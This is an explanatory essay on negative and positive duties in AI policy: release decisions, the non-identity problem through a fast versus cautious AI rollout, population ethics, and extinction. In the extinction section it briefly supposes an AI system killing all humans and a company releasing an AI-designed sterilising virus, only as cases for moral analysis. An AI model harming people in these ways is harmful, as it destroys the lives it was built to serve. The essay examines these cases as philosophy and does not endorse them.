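# Negative and positive duties to present and future generations in AI policy

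## What separates a duty not to harm from a duty to help?

In moral philosophy, a negative duty is a duty to refrain from something, especially from causing harm. A positive duty is a duty to act for others, either by protecting them from harm or by improving their lives. Most people give negative duties more weight. For example, sending a stranger poisoned food seems much worse than sending no food at all, even if the stranger dies either way. Governments and companies face the same distinction when they make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI), but it is harder to apply there because much of the harm at issue is only a risk and many of the people who might suffer it do not exist yet.

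Suppose a company has just trained a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems at the time) and must decide whether to release it. The model is very good at chemistry. Drug firms could use it to find treatments years earlier, but a few customers might use it to make poisons. If the release would harm people, the company has a negative duty to hold the model back. It also has a precautionary duty to limit the risk that its own conduct creates, even before any harm is certain, by testing the model, filtering dangerous requests and monitoring how customers use it. The people who will die of diseases that the model could help cure may also have a claim on the company, which would rest on a positive duty to help them.

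Positive duties include duties to protect and duties to improve. A duty to protect requires preventing harm that comes from other people or from nature, so it covers help against a disease. A duty to improve requires making people better off beyond shielding them from harm. Providing a model that makes better films for healthy, comfortable people falls under the duty to improve, if it falls under any duty.

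The company cannot satisfy everyone here, and what it should do depends partly on whether harming people is worse than failing to help them by the same amount.

### Foot's Rescue case

The British philosopher Philippa Foot gave the modern debate much of its vocabulary. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), she distinguished the duty to aid others from the duty not to interfere with them, and argued that the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure.

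Later writers often return to an example from Foot's essay *Killing and Letting Die*. Rescuers are racing in a jeep to save five people from drowning in the rising tide. In one version, they hear of a sixth person in danger elsewhere, but they have no time to spare and leave him to die. In the other, a man is trapped on the narrow road, and they can reach the five only by driving over him. If the rescuers press on, five people live and one dies in both versions. Yet most people think the rescuers may leave the sixth person but may not drive over the trapped man. Foot's explanation is that leaving the sixth person allows an existing fatal sequence of events to continue, whereas driving over the man starts a new one.

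This distinction rests on the doctrine of doing and allowing, the view that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan noticed that the doctrine does not yield the usual verdict by itself, and MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) agree in *The Paralysis Argument*. Driving on kills the man, but it also saves five people, and saving them is something the rescuers *do*. Someone could therefore accept the doctrine and still hold that the good done to the five outweighs the harm done to the one. Defending the usual verdict also requires the harm-benefit asymmetry, the view that reasons against harming are stronger than reasons for providing an equal benefit.

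A release decision often depends on how much more weight the duty not to harm carries than the duty to help. Suppose that a release would kill ten people and save fifteen who would otherwise have died. If all the deaths count alike, the company should release the model. But if killing one person weighs as much as failing to save two, the ten deaths count as twenty, and the company should hold the model back. The arguments for giving more weight to the duty not to harm do not establish how much more it should have. Foot expressly left open whether a large enough balance of good could justify an injury. Lichtenberg, in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, argues that the gap exists but may be small. A bystander ought to wade in after a drowning child, and someone who pushed the child into the water has a further reason to do so. But if the reason to rescue was already very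 strong, the further reason may add little.

The company's duty not to harm applies even though it does not want anyone to die. Foot imagines a hospital that could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom the staff cannot move. The staff may not make the gas, even though his death would only be a side effect and would not help them save the five.

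### Consequentialists and their critics

Consequentialists judge an act by its results alone. In the strict version that Kagan describes in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, an act is permissible if and only if its consequences are better than those of every available alternative. On this view, neither the doctrine nor the asymmetry matters in itself, and the company should count deaths from delay and deaths from misuse equally. Kagan showed what defenders of the Rescue verdict needed, but he is not one of them. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that nobody can coherently defend a constraint against harming.

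The best-known argument against a moral difference between doing and allowing harm is a pair of cases by James Rachels, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses along with the main replies. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith. Rachels concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die, and that when killing looks worse, something else, such as the motive, must explain why.

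The inference is weaker than it looks. Foot replies that adults have a strict positive duty to save a child in a bath, so Smith and Jones each violate a serious duty, and the two wrongs happen to be equally bad. They need not be equally bad in other cases. Warren Quinn replies that the doctrine concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that an unjustified letting die can be as wicked as an unjustified killing. For example, police officers need less justification than private citizens to enter a home without permission, but when they enter without justification they act at least as badly as a private burglar.

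The trolley problem is harder for defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die to explain. Most people think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one, even though this kills one person, while doing nothing would only let five die. Derek Parfit concluded from such cases that the fact that a threat was heading for someone else is no reason against redirecting it. Frances Kamm responds with a case in which there are five people on each track. If killing and letting die were morally equivalent, the bystander could toss a coin to decide. But the bystander clearly must not divert the trolley, so the distinction still has some weight even when saving more lives outweighs it.

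Intuitions like these do not explain why doing harm should be harder to justify. Foot's explanation is that people have rights to non-interference and separate rights to goods or services, and it typically takes more to justify interfering with someone than to justify withholding a service. Quinn tried to explain why rights against interference should take priority. He argued that if others may injure a man whenever they stand to gain more than he stands to lose, then he has no real say over his own body, and it belongs in effect to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this argument supports protecting some set of rights but does not show that negative rights should be the protected ones. She said Quinn's reasoning would equally support protecting rights over the upper half of the body.

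Fiona Woollard tries to close that gap with the idea of imposition, in which one person's needs or behaviour intrude on what belongs to another. Someone who does harm imposes on the victim's body or property. A rule against ever allowing harm would also impose on people, because it would put their bodies and belongings permanently at the service of others. A person needs protection against both kinds of imposition for her life to be her own.

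Woollard's defence is probably the most complete of the three, but its permission to allow some harms fits AI policy only loosely. A person needs this permission because she has her own life to lead. A ministry of health has no such life, and a large company has one only in a thin sense, so their excuses for failing to help must have another basis, such as their mandate or limited means. The constraint against doing harm applies more easily because it protects victims, who have bodies and lives whatever kind of agent harms them. Woollard has also argued that how the doctrine applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that societies have yet to establish.

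### Effort, strictness and staying still

A person can do harm, and not merely allow it, without moving. Foot made this point in 1967 with the example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more cases. In Jonathan Bennett's, someone finds himself sitting on another person's chest, and she will suffocate if he stays still. In Quinn's, a passenger on a train bound for some drowning people sees a person tied to the track ahead. He could stop the train but lets it run on because he wants to reach the drowning people. Quinn counts this as killing, since the train is acting as the passenger's agent. A company that learns its model is injuring people and leaves it running for the revenue is in much the same position as the passenger.

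Some actions also seem only to allow harm. Suppose a man learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to donate a tenth of his income to save people in a remote village. He phones to stop the donation, and people die as a result, but he seems only to allow their deaths. By contrast, an enemy who pulls away a firefighter's net while someone is falling towards it seems to kill that person. Jeff McMahan explains the difference by asking who provided the protection, whether it requires anything more from that person, and whether it is already working. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland instead treat removing a barrier to harm as a separate category, enabling harm. They argue that people must give up more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid merely allowing it, and more still to avoid doing it. On either account, a company that stops paying to run a free medical model is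 easier to defend than an official who cuts patients off from a model that somebody else provides.

The distinction between negative and positive duties is also different from the distinction between strict and optional duties, though some theorists of justice nearly equate the two. *Duties, Positive and Negative* (Varden, 2021) describes right-wing libertarians, such as Robert Nozick, who hold that the state may force people to respect others' property and persons but may not force them to help the sick or the poor. On this view, refusing to help may be immoral but is not unjust. Other philosophers, including utilitarians and capability theorists, hold that justice itself requires people to help.

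Ordinary morality includes positive duties that leave no room for choice, such as parents' duty to feed their children. Foot uses this example to distinguish a duty's strictness from its strength, since a parent must feed a starving child but may not commit murder to do it.

Negative duties can take a lot of work to fulfil. Lichtenberg argues that burning fuel, buying clothes and owning shares now all contribute to harm at a distance, so the old view that we can easily avoid harming people, just by not robbing or killing them, no longer fits. A buyer who wants no part in sweatshop labour has to find out which factories use it. AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because to avoid releasing a dangerous model they first have to find out whether it is dangerous.

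### Shue's three duties and the place of precaution

Henry Shue argued in *Basic Rights* (1980) that the basic rights, to physical security and to subsistence, each bring three duties: to avoid depriving people of what the right covers, to protect them from others who would deprive them of it, and to aid those who have already lost it. The right to security, for example, requires people to refrain from assault, police and courts to protect against it, and someone to look after the victims. Shue therefore denied that basic rights fit the older division into negative rights, such as the right not to be assaulted, and positive rights, such as the right to food. A post from Oxford University Press, drawing on Shue, adds that political rights are of no use to people who have died early for lack of food. Human rights lawyers use a similar list, which the Center for Economic and Social Rights gives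 in *Legal Duties* as the duties to respect, protect and fulfil.

Shue's argument defeats the idea that negative rights cost nothing, but it does not show that the three duties are equally weighty. A teacher at Pomona College observes in course notes on Shue that failing to pull a drowning child from a bath does far more damage than a feeble old man's attempt at a thrashing, but that violations of negative duties may still be worse in general. The idea of a basic right does not determine how the duties rank. Shue's duties also cover only basic needs. Someone who wants a model released because it will help cure a disease can appeal to his duties of protection and aid, but someone who wants it released because it will make a rich country richer is relying on a duty to improve, which needs a separate argument.

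Precautionary duties, such as testing a model and monitoring its use, derive from the duty not to harm. They look like services to the public because they take money and staff, but a company owes them because of the risk it creates. If it never trained the model, it would owe nobody a safety test of it, whereas the sick would keep whatever claim they had on its help. Precautionary duties therefore have some of the weight of the duty not to harm, within limits, since nearly every activity carries some risk and people tolerate a certain level of it.

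They can also outlast the act that gave rise to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses someone who put poison in a teapot this morning and could still warn the man who will drink from it this afternoon. It seems she must warn him even if she could save five strangers from drowning instead, so her duty is stronger than an ordinary duty to rescue. But if five people are about to drink the poison and she could warn them only by driving over an innocent person, she may not do it, so her duty is weaker than the duty not to kill. A developer that discovers a serious danger in a model already on sale has a duty of roughly this intermediate kind.

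### Baselines, risk and people who do not exist yet

Judging whether the release of an AI model harmed someone requires comparing her condition with another one, called the baseline. Suppose a translator earned $50,000 last year and earns $40,000 now that a company has released its model, but a rival's model would have cut her pay to $40,000 anyway. She has lost $10,000 compared with last year, but nothing compared with what would have happened without the release.

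Developers who point out that a competitor would have released the same thing are using the second measure, the counterfactual baseline, which compares a person's condition with what it would otherwise have been. Howard-Snyder describes a Gestapo officer who tortures a prisoner to death when a colleague would have done exactly the same at the same moment. The prisoner is no worse off by this measure, yet the officer has plainly killed him. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, argues that comparison with a person's earlier condition is more plausible, and adds that a person who is badly off can count as harmed without any comparison. For Unruh, conduct can be harmful either because it makes a difference to someone's harmed condition or because it causally contributes to it, and the officer's conduct is harmful for the second reason. Comparison with an earlier condition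 doesn't work for people not yet conceived, because they have no earlier condition.

The choice of baseline affects people's judgement even when the facts stay the same. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans against a disease that would kill 600. One plan would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Given this description, 72% chose the certain plan. When the researchers instead said that 400 would die under that plan, only 22% chose it. Sceptics take this as evidence that the doctrine of doing and allowing is partly an effect of wording. Kamm replies with a case in which five healthy people will die of snakebite unless they are driven to hospital for antivenom in time, and one healthy person is blocking the road. Running over the one still seems wrong, even though all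 six stand to lose their lives and so the wording favours neither side. This defends the doctrine in clear cases, but it helps less in a dispute over whether delaying a medical AI system "costs" lives or "fails to save" them.

Ex ante risk is a person's chance of harm, judged before the outcome is known. If releasing a model gives each of a million people a one-in-a-million chance of death, the company should expect about one death, yet each person's ex ante risk is tiny. If the release also removes a three-in-a-million chance of death from disease for each person, everyone's ex ante risk falls, even though someone may still die because of the release.

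Views also differ on whose gains and losses count. Person-affecting views hold that an outcome matters only through its effects on particular people, and some versions count only people who already exist. Impersonal views hold that an outcome can be better or worse without being better or worse for anyone in particular. Suppose a policy leads to a million extra people being born in 2150, all of whom have good lives, and affects nobody else. An impersonal view can count that as an improvement, while a person-affecting view that counts only existing people cannot.

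The future generations that raise these problems are people not yet conceived when the decision must be made. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone owes them anything. De-Shalit (1998), in *Future generations, obligations to*, distinguishes three views: that morality does not apply, because future people can do nothing for people now; that providing for them is praiseworthy but optional; and that justice demands respect for their interests.

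A child alive today is a different case from someone not yet conceived, although politicians often speak of "our children" and "future generations" together. A girl born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100. A policy can make her life go worse than it would otherwise have gone, and she has the same rights against injury as any adult. Someone conceived in 2060 may face the same danger in 2100, but that person's existence depends on when two particular people conceive a child. MacAskill and Mogensen point out that a delay of milliseconds is likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so who is born. The objection about reciprocity also doesn't apply to the girl, since in thirty years she may well be paying for the pensions of the people now making the decision.

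## Can people who do not exist yet be harmed or owed existence?

Some harms to people not yet conceived raise no special difficulty. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass safely, the same child would have walked through the wood unhurt, so he has harmed her in the ordinary way. Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a lazy technician who fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, and the leak kills and injures thousands of people two centuries later. An engineer who leaves a flaw in the software that runs a dam does the same kind of harm, if the same people would have lived below the dam anyway.

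The difficulty begins when a decision that lowers people's quality of life also determines which people there are.

### Parfit's depletion case

The timing of conception affects who is born. Parfit holds that a person would never have existed if her parents had not conceived her within a month of when they did. Large policies change whom people meet and when they have children, so they also change who is born. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* cites a European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million births. The effect spreads as those people have children, and Parfit thinks that after a century or two, nobody in a community would have been born if it had chosen a rival policy. He asks how many of his readers could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and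 cars.

In Parfit's case, a community must choose between depleting its resources and conserving them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and then, for many centuries, much worse than it would have been under Conservation, though everyone's life is still worth living. But the people who live in those later centuries would never have existed under Conservation. Parfit thinks philosophers can reasonably disagree about whether causing someone to exist can benefit her. Either way, Depletion is no worse for these people than Conservation, and if causing someone to exist can benefit her, Depletion benefits them.

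On a strict person-affecting view, what is bad must be bad for someone. Anyone who also accepts this view must conclude that the later fall in the quality of life is no reason against Depletion. Parfit and most other philosophers who discuss the case reject this conclusion. The non-identity problem is to explain what the reason against Depletion is.

*The scope of the non-identity problem* (Intergenerational Justice Review, 2019) includes opposing views on how many decisions raise the problem. Jonas Harney argues that virtually any small act may affect who exists in the distant future. Jörg Tremmel argues that the effect looks much smaller under the ideas of causation that lawyers and scientists use. Tremmel may be right that no court would call a climate policy the cause of a particular birth, but the non-identity argument needs only the weaker claim that the person would not otherwise have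 existed.

### A fast and a cautious rollout

Suppose a government must choose how quickly AI will take over most paid work. In a fast rollout this takes ten years, and people now alive become slightly richer. But schools decline because few people need qualifications, and a handful of firms end up owning nearly everything. In a cautious rollout the change takes forty years, and the country avoids most of these problems. The country has a million people in 2226 under either policy, but they are different people. On a scale where 0 marks a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, everyone alive then has a wellbeing of 60 after the fast rollout and 80 after the cautious one.

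Mara is one of the people at 60. If the government had been cautious, she would never have been born, so she would not have reached 80. The fast rollout has not made her, or anyone else in her million, worse off than they would otherwise have been.

Ordinary language hides this. A minister can correctly say that the fast rollout is worse for "the people of 2226", since whoever fits that description will be at 60 rather than 80. Parfit compares such claims to saying that a general always makes his side the winning side, when in fact he changes sides whenever he is about to lose. But the minister's claim does not identify anyone who has lost anything.

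A few philosophers accept that the choice is not wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes David Boonin's explanation of why people resist this conclusion. Low wellbeing usually means that somebody has made a person worse off, and Boonin thinks people carry this association over to the unusual cases where it does not hold. The entry replies that philosophers who clearly distinguish the two still think Depletion is wrong. David Heyd, who also accepts the conclusion, points out that many such choices harm people whose existence does not depend on the choice. Living people gain from the fast rollout in the example, but if the schools declined quickly, it would harm children who are alive today, and the government would have a reason for caution on anyone's view.

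The problem affects positive duties as well. Unruh argues in the Intergenerational Justice Review that it arises whenever a policy would benefit people in the further future at a small cost now. Suppose the country is already heading for 60 and could fund a research programme that would lead to 80. If the country declines, the people at 60 cannot complain that it failed to benefit them, because the programme would have benefited a different million people.

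### Harm without being worse off

Under Lukas Meyer's threshold account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, an act can harm someone by bringing her into existence below a certain level of wellbeing, even if she could not have existed above it. She is harmed because she is worse off than she ought to be, even though the act did not make her worse off than she would have been. If an agent cannot avoid causing this kind of harm, she counts as harming people only if she fails to minimize it.

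With a threshold of 70, the fast rollout harms all one million people, who are at 60, and the cautious rollout harms nobody. The account therefore preserves a negative duty, but this result depends heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is 50, neither policy harms anyone, though the gap between them is still 20. If it is 85, both groups fall short, and the duty to keep the shortfall small favours the cautious rollout.

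Meyer finds it plausible to define the threshold by what is sufficient for people, and basic needs such as food are one way to measure that. Mara probably has enough food but lacks a good school and a share in the country's wealth, so a threshold based on basic needs may well be below 60. A threshold of 70 would need further support, perhaps from the idea that later people should live as well as people do now. One objection in the encyclopedia is that if only equality between generations mattered, it would also be bad in one respect for later people to live better.

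Being left below a threshold cannot be the only way to be harmed. If a thief steals a convertible from a mansion's garage, the owner remains far above any plausible threshold, yet the thief has plainly harmed him. Meyer therefore prefers a disjunctive account, on which an act can harm someone either by leaving her below the threshold or by making her worse off than she would have been if the agent had not interacted with her.

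The disjunctive account may give people already conceived more protection than people conceived later. Parfit describes two medical programmes that would each prevent the same number of children from having the same handicap. One treats fetuses, and the other asks women to wait two months before conceiving. He thinks they are equally worthwhile. On the disjunctive account, cancelling the programme that treats fetuses is arguably worse, because those particular children would have been better off with it. A danger from AI to children alive today would then count for more than an equal danger to people conceived in 2100, but the account does not determine how much more.

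Parfit doubts that harm matters morally if it leaves nobody worse off. Most people see no wrong in a surgeon cutting open a patient's chest to save her life, though doing so would be terrible if it served no purpose. David Wasserman similarly suggests that a flaw in a child's life may seem acceptable if the life is worth living and she could not have existed without the flaw. Most courts have reasoned comparably about "wrongful life" claims, which allege that medical negligence led to the birth of a child with a serious disorder. They have refused to compensate the child because she would not exist if the doctors had done their job.

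In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) keeps closer to the ordinary idea of harm. Someone suffers harm, on this account, if and only if she suffers ill-being (her life goes badly) or her wellbeing is lower than it was before. A child born with a painful condition is harmed in the first way, and a professor who loses a few IQ points to a drug is harmed in the second, even though she remains brilliant. If someone stops a man from buying a winning lottery ticket, he suffers no harm, because he has only missed a benefit.

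Mara has a wellbeing of 60 from birth, which is neither ill-being nor a loss, so the fast rollout has not harmed her. Unruh accepts this result and says that any duty to give future people a better start must rest on beneficence or justice. So in this example, the hybrid account replaces the negative duty with a positive one. The negative duty would remain if the fast rollout led to lives at -10, or if people began at 80 and dropped to 60 when the economy collapsed in their forties. On this account, a particular bad thing within a good life can also be a harm, such as chronic pain caused by the rollout if Mara's 60 were 90 units of good things minus 30 units of that pain.

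However, the hybrid account awkwardly implies that people who live at 80 for forty years and then fall to 60 are harmed, while people who live at 60 throughout are not, even though the first group has better lives. It also implies that wellbeing could decline from 80 to 60 over twenty generations, by one unit between each generation and the next, without harming anyone. The account is probably right about what "harm" means, but other duties must explain much of what troubles people about Depletion.

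Melinda Roberts replies by making the ordinary comparison at an earlier time, before the government decides, when nobody can foresee Mara's conception under either policy. Suppose her chance of existing is one in a trillion in both cases. Her expected wellbeing is then 60 trillionths of a unit under the fast rollout and 80 trillionths under the cautious one, so the government chose the worse prospect for her. This preserves a negative duty, but only if the two chances are about equal. If the fast rollout led to twice as many births, Mara's chance of existing might double, and the same calculation would favour the fast rollout by 120 trillionths to 80. The reply is also of little help with decisions that directly determine who will exist, such as which embryo to implant.

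### Rights, respect and the interests of groups

Rights-based accounts hold that an act can wrong someone without harming her. James Woodward gives the example of an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone on board, so the refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still violated his rights. Gregory Kavka describes a couple who sign a contract for $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise exist, but the couple seem clearly to have violated a right.

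People can act now in ways that will violate the rights future people will have when they exist, even though future people do not exist yet and so have no rights now. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, likewise argues that people can wrong future generations without harming them, and derives humanitarian obligations from those generations' status as bearers of rights.

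Whether the fast rollout violates Mara's rights depends on why her wellbeing is at 60. It probably does if the reason is that the firms that own everything have abolished elections and read her letters, but probably doesn't if the reason is that her flat is small and her work is dull, unless she has a right to more than a decent life. Appealing to rights therefore preserves a negative duty against some causes of low wellbeing and leaves others to positive duties.

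Parfit objects that if Mara is glad to be alive, she would waive any right that had to be violated for her to exist. But someone can be glad to exist and still have a legitimate complaint about how others treated her. A harder objection concerns an enslaved couple who cannot escape. Any child they have will be a slave, so if such a birth violates the child's rights, they seem to do wrong by having one, though few people would say so. One response is that exploitation makes the difference, since Kavka's couple sell their child for gain while the enslaved couple gain nothing unfairly. That response fits the fast rollout quite well, because living people become richer at the expense of later generations.

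Relational accounts focus on how decision makers treat the people who come after them. Rahul Kumar argues that people are entitled to expect those whose choices create them to take reasonable care over serious risks, and that culpably failing to do so wrongs them even if they are no worse off. Wasserman asks whether the decision maker had appropriate concern for the future person. Suppose one government picks the fast rollout to win an election and never considers what life will be like in 2226. Another studies the question carefully and picks the fast rollout because it will save many patients now. Mara is at 60 in both cases, but only the first government has clearly wronged her.

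These accounts preserve a negative duty not to disregard future people, but they offer less help to conscientious officials deciding whether to aim for 60 or 80. Precaution also raises a puzzle, since a measure that prevents Mara from existing hardly protects her from risk. Kumar answers that officials should consider the reasons anyone in a future person's position would typically have, without asking who will occupy that position.

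Edward Page (1999), in *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change*, restates Depletion as a choice between two climate policies and finds that requiring every wrong to have a complainant seems to favour the wrong policy. Nobody in the distant future has a complaint against depletion, while poor people alive now may have one against conservation if it slows their country's growth. Page proposes to solve this by appealing to the interests of groups. A community of Welsh speakers, for example, might exist in 2226 under either rollout, though with different members, and the fast one might leave it weaker, and so worse off, than it would otherwise have been. This supports a negative duty not to harm the community, but only for goods that belong to groups. As Ramon Das observes in the *Intergenerational Justice Review*, the non-identity problem seems to prevent claims about groups from passing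 to their individual members. A critic can therefore ask why harm to the community should matter if no speaker is worse off.

### The impersonal answer

On impersonal views, one outcome can be worse than another even if it harms no one. Parfit suggests that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, the one in which people have a lower quality of life is worse. On this principle the fast rollout is worse, because it leads to a million lives at 60 rather than a million at 80. He also holds that the reason to avoid the worse outcome is equally strong whether or not the same people would live in both.

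The impersonal answer gives the verdict most people want, but it gives the government a reason to bring about better lives, which is closer to a positive duty, without showing that the government has harmed anyone. The difference matters to anyone who thinks that harming weighs more than failing to benefit. Suppose the cautious rollout would cause living people to lose 8 million units, perhaps because the government confiscates shares, and that a harm weighs three times as much as an equal benefit. On the threshold account, the fast rollout leaves a million people 10 units each below the threshold of 70, a harm of 10 million, so caution does less harm. On the impersonal answer, caution brings a benefit of 20 million units through a harm that counts as 24 million, so the government should not impose it. A consequentialist would give harm no extra weight and choose caution.

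Parfit's principle also applies only when the same number of people would exist either way, and extending it is difficult. Suppose the fast rollout would lead to 1.5 million people with a wellbeing of 60 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, this is better than the cautious rollout, by 90 million units to 80 million. On the average view, the cautious rollout is better. But the total view also implies that 100 million people at 1, whose lives are barely worth living, would be better than a million at 80. Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. The average view, in turn, implies that it is worse for a very happy child to be born if everyone else is happier still.

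Critical-level views are meant to keep the total view's advantages, but they subtract a set level from each person's wellbeing before adding up the total. If that level is 50, 1.5 million people at 60 contribute 15 million units and a million people at 80 contribute 30 million, so the cautious rollout is better. But adding a million people at 40, who all have lives worth living, makes the world worse by 10 million units. Adding a hundred thousand people at -10, whose lives are worse than nothing, makes it worse by only 6 million. The view therefore ranks adding the miserable people above adding the people with lives worth living, which Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. The impersonal answer is clearest about the two rollouts when they lead to equal populations, and its difficulties arise when a policy also changes how many people live, as extinction does.

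### The asymmetry in procreation

Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive will suffer constantly and have a wellbeing of -40. Most people think they must not have the child. If the child would instead have a wellbeing of 80, most people think the couple may have it but need not, and that they would not wrong it by deciding against it. Jan Narveson, whose papers of 1967 and 1973 began the modern discussion, expressed the thought behind these judgements when he wrote that people favour "making people happy" but are "neutral" about "making happy people". Philosophers call the two judgements together the procreation asymmetry.

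A person-affecting view explains why the couple need not have the happy child, since nobody exists to complain about its absence. The miserable child is harder for such a view to explain, because if a life at -40 counts against creating someone, a life at 80 would seem to count in favour. Peter Singer and others conclude that the asymmetry is inconsistent. Roberts replies that a person's losses matter only in a future in which she exists. The miserable child would exist to suffer its loss, while the happy child would "lose" its wellbeing only in a future in which it never exists. Johann Frick compares creating people with promising. People have a reason to keep the promises they make, but no reason to make promises just so that they can keep them. Similarly, a parent has reason to ensure that any child she has fares well, but no reason to have a child just so that somebody fares well.

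Meyer's threshold account also yields the asymmetry, because it forbids creating people below the threshold but does not require creating people above it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges, it may give no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to a future with no people. If the best that any policy could achieve were lives at 60, a threshold of 70 would even count against having any future people.

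The asymmetry in its simplest form faces a similar difficulty. Suppose a future would contain a million people at a welfare level of 80 and a thousand at -10. If the miserable lives count against this future and the happy lives don't count in its favor, an empty world is better. Defenders can answer that happy lives may offset miserable ones without giving anyone a reason to create happy lives. This version of the asymmetry is more plausible, but it still gives nobody a reason to ensure that there are future people.

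### Whom extinction would wrong

AI might end humanity in several ways, and they do not all wrong the same people. In a massacre, an AI system kills all eight billion people within a week. In mass infertility, a company releases an AI-designed virus whose only effect is that nobody can have children, and the last person dies comfortably more than a century later. In a voluntary decline, people come to prefer AI companions and freely stop having children.

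The massacre wrongs the people it kills, but it is surprisingly hard to say how a painless death harms them, since a dead person has no level of wellbeing that could be low or lower than before. Erik Carlson, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg press this objection against the hybrid account of harm, which Unruh (2024) defends in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*. Unruh had earlier pointed out that rival accounts face the same difficulty. The puzzle casts no real doubt on the wrong, because taking people's lives against their will violates their right not to be killed, however philosophers classify the loss.

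Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction involves only such wrongs to living people. She uses contractualism, under which an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons against extinction: it would prevent many people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. Only the last two count under contractualism, because people must justify their conduct to particular persons, and someone who will never exist is not one of them. On this view, the massacre is a terrible wrong. The virus is wrong because of the despair it causes and, one may add, because it takes from people a choice about their own lives. The voluntary decline may wrong nobody.

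Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that nothing inherent in contractualism rules out a claim to come into existence. Finneron-Burns and Frick both assume that people cannot be harmed by never existing and so can have no such claim. Parfit's suggestion that causing someone to exist can benefit her gives some reason to doubt this assumption. But if possible people do have such claims, every couple who stops at two children leaves a vast number of them unmet. To preserve the ordinary view of procreation, the claims would have to be weak, or parents' freedom would have to outweigh them easily. Extinction would then wrong possible people only because so many weak claims add up, and contractualists are usually reluctant to add up different people's claims.

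Frick offers a different argument against extinction, which is that humanity has value in its own right, so people have reason to keep it in existence. Someone who values tigers wants the species to survive but need not want as many tigers as possible. Similarly, Frick's argument supports humanity's survival without supporting a larger population. It counts against all three ways of ending humanity, including the voluntary decline, but not because existence is owed to the people who would have been born.

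Samuel Scheffler starts from what living people care about. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their death. Much of what they do might then seem pointless. Few people would spend decades looking for a cure for cancer, for example, if nobody would be left to receive it. The infertility virus could therefore badly damage the lives of people it leaves in perfect health. His argument applies less to a voluntary decline, in which people may have stopped caring whether anyone comes after them.

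Meyer's account of duties towards the future fills part of this gap. He holds that living people should respect the valuable things that earlier generations left for their successors, and the long-term projects of people around them, and so should not wilfully destroy the conditions on which these depend. They owe this to past and present people, even though future people would benefit. On this view, a company that ended humanity would wrong the dead as well as the living. If people lost interest in the future and let everything lapse, they might also fail in a duty to the dead, though it is doubtful that such a duty could require anyone to have children.

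On an impersonal view where good lives add value to the world, every good life that extinction prevents is a loss. If the country in the rollout example had no people in 2226 instead of a million people at 80 units each, the world would be 80 million units worse off in that generation alone. The full loss could be far larger if humanity would otherwise have lasted a long time. Extinction is therefore enormously bad on this view, even if the unborn are not its victims. The view also implies that there is a reason to create happy people in ordinary times, which those who accept the asymmetry deny.

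The negative duty is therefore hard to apply to the unborn. A person who is never born loses nothing she had and suffers no ill-being, so preventing her existence does not harm her on the hybrid or threshold accounts. If harming someone carries extra weight, that weight applies to the eight billion people killed in the massacre. The future lives count as benefits the world will not receive, unless the unborn have claims of the kind that Beard and Kaczmarek defend.

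### Where the disagreement matters for policy

The largest dangers from AI may not involve the non-identity problem. Everyone who will be 25 or older at the end of 2050 has already been born. If an AI system killed most of humanity that year, nearly all the adults who died would be people who are alive now, and we could explain why the people responsible had wronged them without using any of the disputed theories. We could also explain without those theories why someone who leaves behind a danger wrongs the future people it harms, if they would have existed anyway. Creating people whose lives are worse than nothing is also wrong on almost every view. Heyd is an exception, because he thinks nobody can compare such a life with never existing.

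These wrongs do not depend on what counts as "extinction". Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, and some people would not call humanity extinct if AI systems carried on its culture. People killed by an AI system would have the same complaint whether or not humanity counted as extinct.

Views differ on policies that lead to different people existing, with lives that are good but less good than those of the people who would otherwise have existed. On the threshold account, the fast rollout is harmful if the threshold is above 60. On the impersonal view, it is wrong whether or not it harms anyone. On the hybrid account, any objection has to rest on beneficence or justice, and Boonin thinks the rollout does not wrong the people of 2226. Views also differ on a quiet end to humanity that nobody resists. The impersonal view and Frick's argument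 both count against it, while contractualism may permit it. A positive duty to ensure that large numbers of happy people exist has the narrowest support, because it requires either an impersonal view or claims held by the unborn.

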